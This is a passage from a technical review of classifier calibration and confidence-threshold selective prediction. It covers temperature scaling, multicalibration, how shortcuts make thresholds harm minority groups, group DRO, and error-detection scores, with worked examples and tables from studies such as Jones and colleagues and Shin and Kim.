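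Błasiok and colleagues' point about memorising small training sets explains part of the change, since newer networks learn from very large ones. It would explain the lack of overconfidence but not the underconfidence, and Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence.

Their tests on damaged images are more relevant to training bias. The tests used 19 kinds of damage, such as fog, blur and compression, at five levels of severity. As the damage grew worse, calibration error rose in the older networks, as earlier studies had found, but fell in the newer ones. The newer networks had started out underconfident, and their accuracy dropped faster than their confidence. This partly cancelled the underconfidence, so their calibration error fell even though they had not become better at judging damaged images.

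Temperature scaling on clean images removes this margin. For EVA, another newer network, scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at severity level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5. A developer who recalibrates on familiar data may therefore make confidence worse on unfamiliar data, even though every test on familiar data shows an improvement.

The ImageNet results also don't carry over to other fields. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on skin-lesion images and then damaged the test images, calibration error again rose along with classification error, even for the newer networks.

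Results for language models are also mixed. Mattei and Loureiro describe these models as fairly well calibrated after their initial training but less so after fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. In Delaunay's tests, the four decision models with at least 4 billion parameters were right on 97% to 100% of the emergency cases but had calibration errors of 0.09 to 0.11. Because these models made so few mistakes, nearly all of that error must be underconfidence. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, was overconfident on the same cases, averaging 78% confidence but only 64% accuracy.

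### One temperature for opposite errors

If the earlier classifier that gives 95% confidence to both groups has two classes, raising the common group's confidence to 98% would require a temperature of 0.76, while lowering the rare group's to 68% would require 3.9. The temperature that minimises cross-entropy on the mixture is exactly 1, which leaves both groups at 95%.

Networks that learn shortcuts have this problem. Kina and Petersen point out that a network that calibrates each group to its own training prevalence must be overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other when the prevalences should be equal. A single temperature can't correct both groups, so Kina and Petersen recalibrate each group separately. A single temperature also can't correct for a change in prevalence.

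With two classes, softmax confidence can't fall below 50%, so if a classifier is right in only 20% of misaligned cases, its confidence in those cases will be at least 30 points too high at any temperature.

Temperature scaling also doesn't change how cases rank by confidence when there are two classes. If the logits differ by $d$, the confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-d/T})$, which increases with $d$ at any temperature $T$.

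With three or more classes, the order can change, because confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here are two inputs before and after scaling with a temperature of 2:

| Input | Class probabilities before | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
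| Second | 0.52, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The second input has higher confidence than the first before the temperature changes and lower confidence afterward. The predicted class never changes, and nothing guarantees that the new order is better. If two inputs from different groups have the same class probabilities, their confidence will be equal at every temperature.

### Does low calibration error go with shortcuts?

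A shortcut that works on the test data can improve both accuracy and calibration there. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) looked for this effect in five language models from the BERT generation, each fine-tuned on eight tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic and recognising irony.

They identified shortcuts in two steps. First, they estimated how much each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) contributed to a prediction by moving step by step from a blank input to the real one and adding up the effects on the output, and they kept the three most influential tokens. Second, they ranked all tokens by the strength of their association with each label in the dataset. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if its most influential tokens were also in the top 5% for the predicted label.

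By this measure, every model relied on shortcuts for more than half of its predictions on every task. Bihani and Rayz give an example of a resulting error, in which a model filed a world news story about the United States seeking better ties with "oil-rich Venezuela" under business. They conclude that models with lower calibration error tended to rely more on shortcuts. They name BERT and RoBERTa as better calibrated and more reliant on shortcuts, and DeBERTa and BART as the reverse.

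Their detailed results support this less clearly. Averaging each model's figures over the eight tasks gives:

| Model | Predictions relying on shortcuts | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84% | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa | 83% | 0.21 |
| ALBERT | 82% | 0.19 |
| RoBERTa | 80% | 0.17 |
| BART | 80% | 0.20 |

The pattern holds on some tasks, such as judging whether sentences are grammatical, where BERT relied on shortcuts most (67%) and had the lowest ECE (0.11). But when classifying questions, BERT again relied on shortcuts most (97%) and had by far the highest ECE (0.39). The shortcut measure also counts legitimate evidence, such as using the word "awesome" to call a review positive. Bihani and Rayz measured calibration and shortcut use on the same tasks, so their results don't show what happens to confidence when the shortcuts stop working.

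Delaunay's 2026 results on HANS support the claim that low calibration error on ordinary data is poor evidence that a model avoids shortcuts. The smallest decision model had a lower expected calibration error than the largest on ordinary inference problems (0.037 versus 0.049) but a much higher one on HANS (0.21 versus 0.032). The tests used only 150 to 300 problems per dataset, too few to separate 0.037 from 0.049 reliably, but the gap on HANS is far larger than chance would explain.

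### Calibration within many groups

The main response to the problem of averages is to require calibration in many groups at once, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. A developer specifies a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance $\alpha$. Among the cases in each group that receive a given probability, the true average must lie within $\alpha$ of that probability, apart from a small share of exceptions. The collection can be very large, such as every group defined by a combination of four attributes.

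Their algorithm searches for a group and a probability level where the predictions are wrong on average, corrects those predictions and repeats until it finds no more. When used to predict whether the classifier is right, it would change the rare group's confidence from 95% to 68% and the common group's to 98%. Because the correction uses both group membership and the original score, it can separate cases to which temperature scaling gives the same confidence. A threshold of 0.90 would then withhold predictions for the rare group.

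The number of labelled cases required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups is cheap. Small groups are expensive. If the smallest group makes up a share $\gamma$ of the population, the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{\ln(\text{number of groups})}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}.$$

Shrinking the smallest group from 10% to 1% multiplies the bound on the sample size by about 32. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, since the corrected predictor's expected squared error exceeds the original's by less than $6\alpha$.

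Multicalibration protects against one kind of training bias. If the groups become more or less common but the cases within each group stay the same, the confidence stays calibrated. With equal numbers of common and rare cases, for example, the corrected classifier's average confidence and accuracy would both be 83%.

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran 40,000 experiments on eight datasets. They found that models with good overall calibration were often already fairly well calibrated within groups, while poorly calibrated models had more to gain from this post-processing. This fits the earlier proof that ordinary training calibrates groups that the model can recognise. But both results concern groups in data like the training data.

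The developer must also think of the right groups. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) notes that the method may overlook groups that nobody specified. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) instead needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It trains decision trees on those features and the model's current prediction to find regions where the prediction is wrong, and repeats this until results on validation data stop improving. Meta uses it on hundreds of models. In live tests, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, which fits one multiplier and one constant, on 24 of 27 models. But it can find a group only if the listed features identify it, so a list of patient attributes that doesn't record chest drains would not be enough to separate patients with drains from those without.

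The measurement can also miss large errors in rare groups. Some versions of multicalibration error multiply a group's error by its share of the population, and *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) points out that a small group can then have a small score despite a large error. In the worked example, the rare group's 27-point error would count as 2.7 points. If the group made up 1% of cases, the same error would count as 0.27 points.

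The guarantee also applies only to the population and labels in the calibration data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say their method does not address "unfair" data, because it depends only on the joint distribution of predictions, outcomes and features. If annotators missed 80% of the true cases in a group, multicalibration would match the confidence in that group to their labels.

Differences between populations also matter in practice. In Meta's evaluation of 120 models, MCGrad reduced the ECE of 86% and roughly halved it for the median model, but in the worst tenth the ECE rose by at least 7.6%. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and traced most of the failures to mistakes in specifying the training and test data. In some cases, the two sets clearly came from different populations.

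## What happens when only confident predictions are accepted

On most test sets, raising the confidence threshold makes the accepted predictions more accurate on average. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed that raising it can also make accepted predictions less accurate in the group where the classifier was already least accurate.

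### Margins

Jones and colleagues first put softmax confidence on a different scale. For two classes and a softmax confidence of $p$, the rescaled confidence is

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 0 at 50%, 1 at 88% and 2 at 98%. The order of the cases stays the same. The margin of a case is $c$ if the prediction is right and $-c$ if it is wrong, so a margin of −2 means a wrong prediction with 98% confidence.

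A threshold $\tau$ on this scale accepts right predictions with margins of at least $\tau$ and wrong predictions with margins of at most $-\tau$. It withholds everything in between. If $F(t)$ is the share of cases with a margin of at most $t$, the accuracy of the accepted predictions is

$$A_F(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{1 - F(\tau) + F(-\tau)}.$$

The numerator is the share of cases the system accepts and gets right, and $F(-\tau)$ is the share it accepts and gets wrong. The formula applies to the whole population or to one group.

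With two classes, the margin is half the network's log-odds for the true label. A shortcut that shifts the log-odds by a constant therefore raises the margins of aligned cases and lowers those of misaligned cases.

### Five datasets

Jones and colleagues used five datasets in which earlier work had found shortcuts. They trained a standard network on each in the ordinary way and formed a group for every combination of label and shortcut. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy when the system accepts every prediction.

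| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Network | Worst-group accuracy as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or other hair in photographs | Gender | ResNet-50 | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | ResNet-50 | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung on X-rays | A support device, such as a chest drain | DenseNet-121 | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic online comments | Mention of a Christian identity | BERT | Mixed |
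| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words such as "never" | BERT | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose with the confidence threshold on all five datasets. On CelebA, the group with the lowest accuracy was typically blond men, who appear in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. The more confident the network was about a photograph in this group, the more likely it was to be wrong.

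On MultiNLI, the threshold raised accuracy in every group, but unequally. When the system withheld half of all predictions, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20. The error rate fell by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three quarters in the next-worst.

The X-ray dataset exaggerates a real correlation. Jones and colleagues selected the training images so that the presence of a device matched the presence of fluid in 90% of them. The worst group was typically patients with fluid and no device.

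Jones and colleagues found similar patterns when they measured confidence with Monte Carlo dropout instead of softmax. This method runs a network several times with random parts switched off and treats stable outputs as confident. Its results were slightly worse.

### Why a higher threshold can lower accuracy

One of their theorems, Proposition 1, gives conditions under which accuracy can only move in one direction. The distribution of margins must be symmetric about its mean $\mu$. It must also be left-log-concave, which means that $\ln F(t)$ is a concave function of $t$ for all $t \le \mu$. Normal and uniform distributions qualify, as does an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread. Under these conditions, as $\tau$ rises,

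$$A_F(\tau) \;\begin{cases} \text{increases} & \text{if } A_F(0) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \\ \text{decreases} & \text{if } A_F(0) < \tfrac{1}{2}. \end{cases}$$

A threshold helps a group where the classifier is right at least half the time and harms a group where it is usually wrong. Conversely, a symmetric distribution must be left-log-concave if accuracy increases with the threshold for every shifted copy of it that starts at 50% accuracy or more.

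Raising the threshold $\tau$ increases accuracy when it removes accepted errors at a higher relative rate than accepted correct predictions. If $f$ is the density of the margins, these rates are $f(-\tau)/F(-\tau)$ for errors and $f(\tau)/(1-F(\tau))$ for correct predictions. By symmetry about $\mu$, the second rate equals $f(2\mu-\tau)/F(2\mu-\tau)$, so both rates are values of $f/F$. For a normal distribution, $\ln F$ is concave everywhere, so $f/F$ is larger further to the left. Errors therefore disappear faster when $\mu$ is positive, because $-\tau$ is then to the left of $2\mu-\tau$, and correct predictions disappear faster when $\mu$ is negative.

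Suppose that 90% of cases have margins from a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, and that the other 10%, the minority, have margins with mean −0.5 and the same standard deviation. The formula for $A_F(\tau)$ gives:

| Threshold $\tau$ | Softmax confidence | Share of all cases accepted | Average accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 87% | 31% |
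| 1 | 88% | 67% | 95% | 18% |
| 2 | 98% | 29% | 98% | 9% |

As the threshold rises, accepted predictions for the minority become less accurate, even though the threshold appears to work very well when judged only by average accuracy. The minority makes up 1,000 of the 10,000 cases. Its accepted wrong predictions fall from 691 to 309 and then to 67, but its accepted correct predictions fall proportionally faster, from 309 to 67 and then to 6. The minority's share of all accepted errors grows from 53% to 97%.

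A stricter threshold for the minority group alone would not fix this, because accuracy in that group is highest, at 31%, when the system accepts every prediction. The system could avoid accuracy this low only by withholding all predictions for the group, which requires knowing who belongs to it.

Proposition 1 covers each group in this example but not the average, since an unequal mixture of two normal distributions isn't symmetric. It also doesn't explain the mixed results on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, where the classifier was right more than half of the time in the worst group, but accuracy there rose and then fell as the threshold increased. The margins in these groups had a long left tail of very confident errors. Jones and colleagues extended the theorem to some skewed distributions, but not to this combination of accuracy above half and a long left tail, and left open what causes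 such reversals.

### The same effect without training on the task

Newer models show the switch at 50% quite clearly. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested two versions of CLIP and a related model, SigLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with short descriptions of the classes. The models had not been trained on Waterbirds, so any association between birds and backgrounds came from their general pretraining. The confidence score was the difference between the two highest logits, which ranks images in the same order as softmax confidence when there are two classes.

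Sahoo and colleagues ran each model once with simple descriptions ("a photo of a waterbird") and once with the names of 200 species. The species names gave higher accuracy. The table shows error rates among accepted predictions, with thresholds set to accept about 90% or 70% of images.

| Model and descriptions | Worst group, 90% accepted | Worst group, 70% accepted | All images, 90% accepted | All images, 70% accepted |
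|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, simple | 57.2% | 60.8% | 27.9% | 24.6% |
| LAION CLIP, simple | 73.0% | 78.6% | 37.2% | 34.7% |
| SigLIP, simple | 51.2% | 52.7% | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI CLIP, species | 30.6% | 24.0% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| LAION CLIP, species | 30.0% | 21.4% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| SigLIP, species | 6.7% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

The overall error rate fell in all six rows. The worst group's error rate rose in the three rows where it started above 50%, though only slightly for SigLIP, and fell in the other three. This is the direction Proposition 1 predicts, but Sahoo and colleagues did not check whether the margins met its conditions.

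The threshold also helped in the worst setting of NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings such as grass, water and dim light. OpenAI CLIP's error rate fell from 18.0% to 6.6% in that setting and from 11.4% to 3.8% overall. The models were right most of the time in every setting, so a difficult background didn't make their confidence misleading.

### A comparison that ignores groups

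Accuracy in the worst group can rise, but by less than it should. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a group-agnostic reference that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong predictions, but picks them at random from all the right and all the wrong predictions. Average accuracy is therefore the same, and any difference in accuracy within a group comes from how the confidence score treats that group.

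Let $C(\tau)$ be the share of cases that the system accepts and gets right, and $I(\tau)$ the share that it accepts and gets wrong. With a subscript $g$ for shares within group $g$, the reference's accuracy in that group is

$$\tilde{A}_g(\tau) = \frac{C_g(0)\,\dfrac{C(\tau)}{C(0)}}{C_g(0)\,\dfrac{C(\tau)}{C(0)} + I_g(0)\,\dfrac{I(\tau)}{I(0)}}.$$

In the example with two normal distributions, a threshold of 1 keeps 72% of all correct predictions and 28% of all wrong ones. If it kept the same shares within the minority, accuracy there would rise from 31% to 53%. Instead, it falls to 18%. At a threshold of 2, minority accuracy would be 73% if the overall shares applied, but it is actually 9%.

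The reference can't be used in practice because it requires knowing in advance which predictions are right. It is also a modest standard, since it only spreads the benefit of withholding evenly. Softmax confidence still fell substantially short of it in the worst group on the five datasets. Sahoo and colleagues found the same in five of their six Waterbirds settings. For instance, with species names and about 80% of images accepted, OpenAI CLIP's worst-group error rate was 28.1%, against 22.7% for the reference. They found no clear shortfall on NICO++.

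Jones and colleagues also proved a condition that a classifier must meet to match the reference at every threshold. It applies when accuracy is above 50% in the worst group and higher still elsewhere:

$$\frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{f_{\text{worst}}(0)} \le \frac{\text{error rate in the other groups}}{\text{error rate in the worst group}}.$$

The densities at 0 describe borderline cases, with confidence close to 50%, which a rising threshold withholds first. The condition therefore requires the worst group's share of borderline cases to be at least as large as its share of errors. For example, if the worst group makes up 10% of cases and has an error rate of 40%, compared with 5% elsewhere, it accounts for 47% of all errors and must also supply at least 47% of the borderline cases. A shortcut makes the condition harder to meet because it makes the classifier confident in many of the group's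 errors.

If the two distributions have the same log-concave shape and differ only in position, the classifier cannot beat the reference at any threshold. A shortcut produces this situation when it adds the same constant to every case's log-odds and the remaining evidence is equally strong in aligned and misaligned cases. Jones and colleagues found that the margins on CheXpert-device nearly fit this pattern.

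Using the same threshold for every group can also disadvantage one group by withholding more of its predictions. In the two-group example, a threshold of 1 accepts 70% of majority cases but only 38% of minority cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups and calls handing uncertain cases to people "far from a neutral fix". Whether this causes harm depends on what happens to the withheld cases. A patient whose X-ray goes to a radiologist may be better off, while an applicant whose case goes into a long queue may not be. Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could use uncertainty as a pretext for withholding decisions from people it prefers not to serve. They recommend reporting results by group and documenting what happens to withheld cases.

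*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) is more optimistic. It treats withholding some predictions as a way to make a classifier both fair and accurate, although the classifier then makes fewer predictions. It too warns that using one threshold for all groups can lead to large differences in error rates between them.

### Training for the worst group

Since the trouble starts with unequal accuracy before any threshold, Jones and colleagues tried to remove that inequality in training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so blond men, who make up 0.9% of the CelebA training photographs, have little influence on it. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the average loss in whichever group currently has the highest:

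$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}(\theta) \mid g\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.

Training with group DRO largely removed the effect. The groups' accuracies were much closer when the system accepted every prediction. As the threshold rose, accuracy in the worst group increased on all five datasets at about the rate of the group-agnostic reference, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Although group DRO targets only the loss, it also made the groups' margin distributions much more alike, so one threshold suited all the groups.

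The change of objective may not explain all of the improvement on the three image datasets, because the group DRO networks there also had a much heavier penalty on large weights than the ordinary ones. On the two text datasets, the penalty was the same for both, and the improvement still appeared.

The main obstacle to using group DRO is that it needs a group label for every training example, as do many other methods for correcting shortcuts. It doesn't need group labels for new cases once the classifier is in use. Very small groups are also a problem. The Waterbirds dataset, for example, has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land.

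After training with group DRO, accuracy in two MultiNLI groups still dropped at very high thresholds. Jones and colleagues read the 20 examples from these groups with the most confident predictions and found that 17 had the wrong label. Few real errors may remain at such thresholds, so wrong test labels can account for most of the measured error rate.

### Rare conditions in intensive care

In clinical data, a related problem affects cases that are simply rare. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied networks that use patient records and chest X-rays to estimate whether someone in intensive care has each of 25 conditions. For each condition, the system withheld the predictions with the highest entropy, which are also the least confident because there are only two possible answers.

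Withholding low-confidence predictions lowered the AUROC, which measures how well a network ranks patients with a condition above patients without it, when it should have made the remaining predictions better. For MedFuse, a network that combines both kinds of data, the AUROC was 0.739 with every prediction accepted and 0.705 on average across thresholds. It also fell for the four other networks, including two that used only one kind of data. Results varied widely between conditions, and Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failures to poor calibration on patients with rarer conditions.

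Part of this fall could occur even with perfect calibration. Suppose a network gives 500 patients a 40% probability of a condition and 9,500 patients a 5% probability, and both figures are right. It predicts "absent" for everyone. If the system withholds the least confident 5% of predictions, doctors examine those 500 patients and find 200 who have the condition. The system accepts "absent" for the other 9,500, of whom 475 have it.

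| | All predictions | Accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Patients with the condition | 675 | 475 |
| Accuracy | 93% | 95% |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The threshold has withheld the right cases and accuracy has improved, but the AUROC falls because the patients who were easiest to identify are no longer in the accepted set. A falling AUROC therefore doesn't prove that the confidence is wrong. Even so, 70% of patients with the condition receive a confident "absent" that no doctor checks.

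MedFuse had an average calibration error of only 2 percentage points per condition, but 49 points when Lechuga López and colleagues counted only patients who had the condition. If 5% of patients had a condition, a network that gave every patient a 5% probability would be well calibrated, yet its error on the second measure would be 95 points. The 49-point error therefore shows that patients with rare conditions often receive low probabilities, but not necessarily that those probabilities are miscalibrated.

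Giving rare positive cases more weight in training raised MedFuse's average AUROC across thresholds from 0.705 to 0.764, but the overall calibration error rose from 2 points to 5. Gains across the networks varied by condition and were rarely statistically significant. Temperature scaling left MedFuse's average AUROC at 0.705, as expected, because it doesn't change the order of two-class predictions.

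### Satellite images under cloud and noise

A threshold can also stop working when the quality of the inputs drops. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple softmax classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained on satellite or ordinary photographs, for four kinds of aerial and satellite data. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity and measured how much accuracy improved when the system withheld the least confident 10% of predictions.

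The gain shrank towards zero as the damage increased. For four encoders it fell slightly below zero, which means the withheld predictions were right more often than the accepted ones. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that withholding predictions can't prevent errors that the model makes confidently.

Accuracy itself also collapsed, and this limits what any confidence score could have achieved. If accuracy is $a$ and all of the withheld 10% are wrong, accuracy rises to $a/0.9$, a gain of one ninth of $a$:

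| Test images | Average accuracy | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 84% | 9.3 points |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 47% | 5.2 points |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 3.8 points |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 1.7 points |
| Sensor noise, level 5 | 8% | 0.9 points |

Under the heaviest cloud, even a perfect score would have gained less than two points. Motion blur gives better evidence about confidence, because accuracy remained well above chance. Lehmann and colleagues also measured how far the ranking of predictions by confidence fell short of a perfect ranking across all thresholds, where 0 is perfect. This figure rose from 0.045 to 0.148 as blur increased, so confidence became worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones.

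These results concern a change in the input to networks that had not learned a misleading association from their training data. The damage affected images of every class, whereas the shortcuts that Jones and colleagues studied harm particular groups while average accuracy stays high. A sample of labelled cases from almost anywhere would reveal the problem under heavy cloud, but it could easily miss a small group of confident errors.

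### Cases that no reviewer sees

All of these studies could count confident errors because they had labels for every test case. Once a classifier is deployed, the true answer is often known only for cases that a person reviews. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can assess the accuracy of people or machines on cases that never receive a label.

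Reviewed cases can even give false reassurance about the others. Take the example with two normal distributions again, with a threshold of 88% softmax confidence:

| Softmax confidence | Reviewed? | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–73% | Yes | 62% | 44% |
| 73–88% | Yes | 81% | 32% |
| Above 88% | No | 95% | 18% |

A reviewer who doesn't know about the minority sees accuracy rise with confidence and can reasonably expect it to be even higher above the threshold, which is true on average. A reviewer who compared the groups would see accuracy fall as confidence rises in the minority's cases below the threshold, but would have no cases from above it to confirm that the trend continues.

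*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls a model's high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns". In its example, a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats learns to go by colour and confidently labels a white dog as a cat. Picking the least confident cases for people to label, as is usual, won't find white dogs. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead search among the confident predictions, which requires someone to audit accepted cases.

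A confidence threshold can flag many rare cases for human review and still miss many others. In *Too Much of the Same* (2026), Pesenti, Teso and colleagues trained a classifier on chest X-rays, 3.2% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the system accepted the most confident 90% of its predictions, it sent 48% of the collapsed-lung cases to human reviewers, nearly five times the rate for cases in general. The other 52% were never reviewed, although the classifier may have labeled some of them correctly.

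The mix of cases people receive can also affect their judgement. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 participants to classify 150 galaxy images that an automatic system had handed over. Participants who received a very unbalanced set made more mistakes on the more common class, whichever class that was. Further analysis suggested that they expected a more even mix and doubted their judgement when the same answer kept recurring. The participants were not specialists, so radiologists might behave differently. But a threshold chosen by assuming that human accuracy is fixed could be wrong for the cases people actually receive.

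Confident errors can also enter the next round of training. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) considers systems that get expert labels only for the cases they hand over to experts. If such a system retrains on its own predictions as if they were true labels, an initial bias can spread to the new classifier and to the rule that decides which cases people see. In the two-group example, a threshold of 1 would add 375 automatically labeled minority cases to the training data for every 10,000 cases processed, and 309 of those labels would be wrong.

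## Whether other signals detect errors that softmax confidence misses

A system that accepts confident predictions without review needs some other signal to find the wrong ones among them. Researchers have proposed many, such as distances between internal features, stability under small changes to the input, and disagreement between several networks. Few beat softmax confidence in large comparisons, and most rely on the same network and training data.

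### How softmax confidence compares

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed softmax confidence as a baseline and found that it ranked correct predictions above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. Wrong predictions still had an average confidence of 86%, 80% and 66%, respectively, and a digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

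Over the next few years, several research communities developed supposedly better scores, but each tested them on its own kind of problem. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared softmax confidence with eleven other scores on the same six image datasets. They measured the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all possible thresholds. This measure depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how well the score ranks correct predictions above errors, which matters because some methods change the classifier itself.

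The table shows some of their results for convolutional networks. Monte Carlo dropout here averages the softmax outputs of 50 runs. ConfidNet adds a component that estimates the probability of the true class. Deep Gamblers trains the network with an option to withhold its prediction, and DeVries and Taylor's method trains a separate confidence output.

| Score | Wildlife photographs | Tissue, familiar hospitals | Tissue, new hospital | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, damaged images |
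|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 6.2% | 1.0% | 14.3% | 7.0% | 28.9% |
| Softmax with Monte Carlo dropout | 5.3% | 0.7% | 15.1% | 6.7% | 26.9% |
| ConfidNet | 14.3% | 0.5% | 13.2% | 7.3% | 29.0% |
| Deep Gamblers | 10.1% | 0.4% | 21.8% | 9.0% | 31.1% |
| DeVries and Taylor | 9.6% | 3.4% | 28.2% | 9.1% | 32.7% |

ConfidNet did slightly better than softmax confidence on the tissue images but had more than twice its error rate on the wildlife photographs. Deep Gamblers was the best of the five at familiar hospitals but much worse than softmax at a new one. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines, with or without dropout, across a realistic range of failures. The main exception was images of entirely new classes.

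Softmax confidence was the best available score, but the average error rate among predictions accepted with it was still 14 times as high at the new hospital as at familiar hospitals. This was partly because the classifier itself was less accurate at the new hospital.

The same study found that rounding makes softmax confidence look worse than it is. Computers usually store these numbers with 32 bits, which rounds a confidence very close to 1 to exactly 1. For an accurate vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of predictions, leaving them tied. Computing with 64 bits raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95. The rounding doesn't affect a threshold of 0.90, but it does affect any system that selects only the very safest predictions.

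Later comparisons mostly had similar results. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested softmax confidence and 18 other existing scores on shifted versions of ImageNet. On each of the three networks with full results, softmax confidence had the highest average AUROC or was within 0.0002 of it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) cites a medical-image benchmark in which no single score was best in every setting.

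These comparisons cover only part of training bias. Jaeger and colleagues thoroughly tested kinds of input missing from the training data, including held-out subclasses, damaged images and new classes. They did not test systematically wrong labels or shortcuts that stop working in use, and they averaged their results over whole test sets. Softmax confidence could rank first on such tests and still fail on a small group of misaligned cases. Jones and colleagues found this kind of failure when they measured worst-group accuracy.

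### Distance from the training features

A network can compute evidence that an input is unusual without that evidence affecting its softmax confidence. Suppose a network has two final-layer features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the logits of its two classes differ by $2z_1$. Suppose also that $z_2$ stayed between −1 and 1 for every training image. An input with features (2, 8) is unlike any training image, but it gets the same 98.2% confidence as an input with features (2, 0).

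Real networks have many more features, such as the 768 in the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Softmax confidence reduces them to a single number, so near any given input, a small step changes it noticeably in only one direction and leaves it almost unchanged in the 767 directions at right angles to that one. Every single-number score has this property, including the one Shin and Kim propose, so the property doesn't prove that softmax confidence misses anything useful. Shin and Kim present this property only as a necessary condition, then test which of the ignored variation helps detect errors.

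Most of the information in feature distances does not help detect errors that softmax confidence misses. These distances largely measure how clearly an input belongs to one class, which the softmax output already reflects. For example, comparing an image with training images of its predicted class, instead of all training images, raised the AUROC of a distance score by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with softmax confidence.

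Their detector, CANARY, therefore removes the main directions of variation before measuring any distance:

1. It takes the features of the training images that the network classifies correctly and discards the 512 directions in which they vary most.
2. For a new image, it measures the distance from the remaining part of its features to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class.
3. It turns this distance into a percentile $s_r$, the share of correctly classified validation images that lie further away. It turns the softmax confidence into a percentile $s_m$, the share of those images with lower confidence.
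4. It combines the two with a weight $w$ chosen on ordinary validation data:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1 - w) \ln s_r.$$

The weight on softmax confidence, $w$, ranged from 0.95 for networks whose confidence ranked errors well to 0.70 for the weakest network. Suppose 60% of the validation images have lower confidence than a new image, but only 1% lie further from their class. Softmax confidence alone would give the image a value of 0.60. The combined value $e^S$ is 0.18 with $w = 0.70$ and 0.49 with $w = 0.95$, so at the higher weight even a very unusual image's value falls only a little.

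Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 shifts each, for a total of 385 conditions. The shifts were 15 kinds of image damage at five levels of severity, a set of hard-to-classify natural photographs, and a set of drawings and other renditions. CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 conditions. In the other three it did worse, but the differences were within the variation between random seeds.

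However, many of the gains are small. The table gives averages over the 77 shifts. Excess error is the average error rate among accepted predictions minus the lowest possible rate for a network of the same accuracy.

| Network | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, CANARY | Excess error, softmax | Excess error, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 5.82% | 5.78% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 6.14% | 5.69% |
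| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 8.75% | 7.80% |

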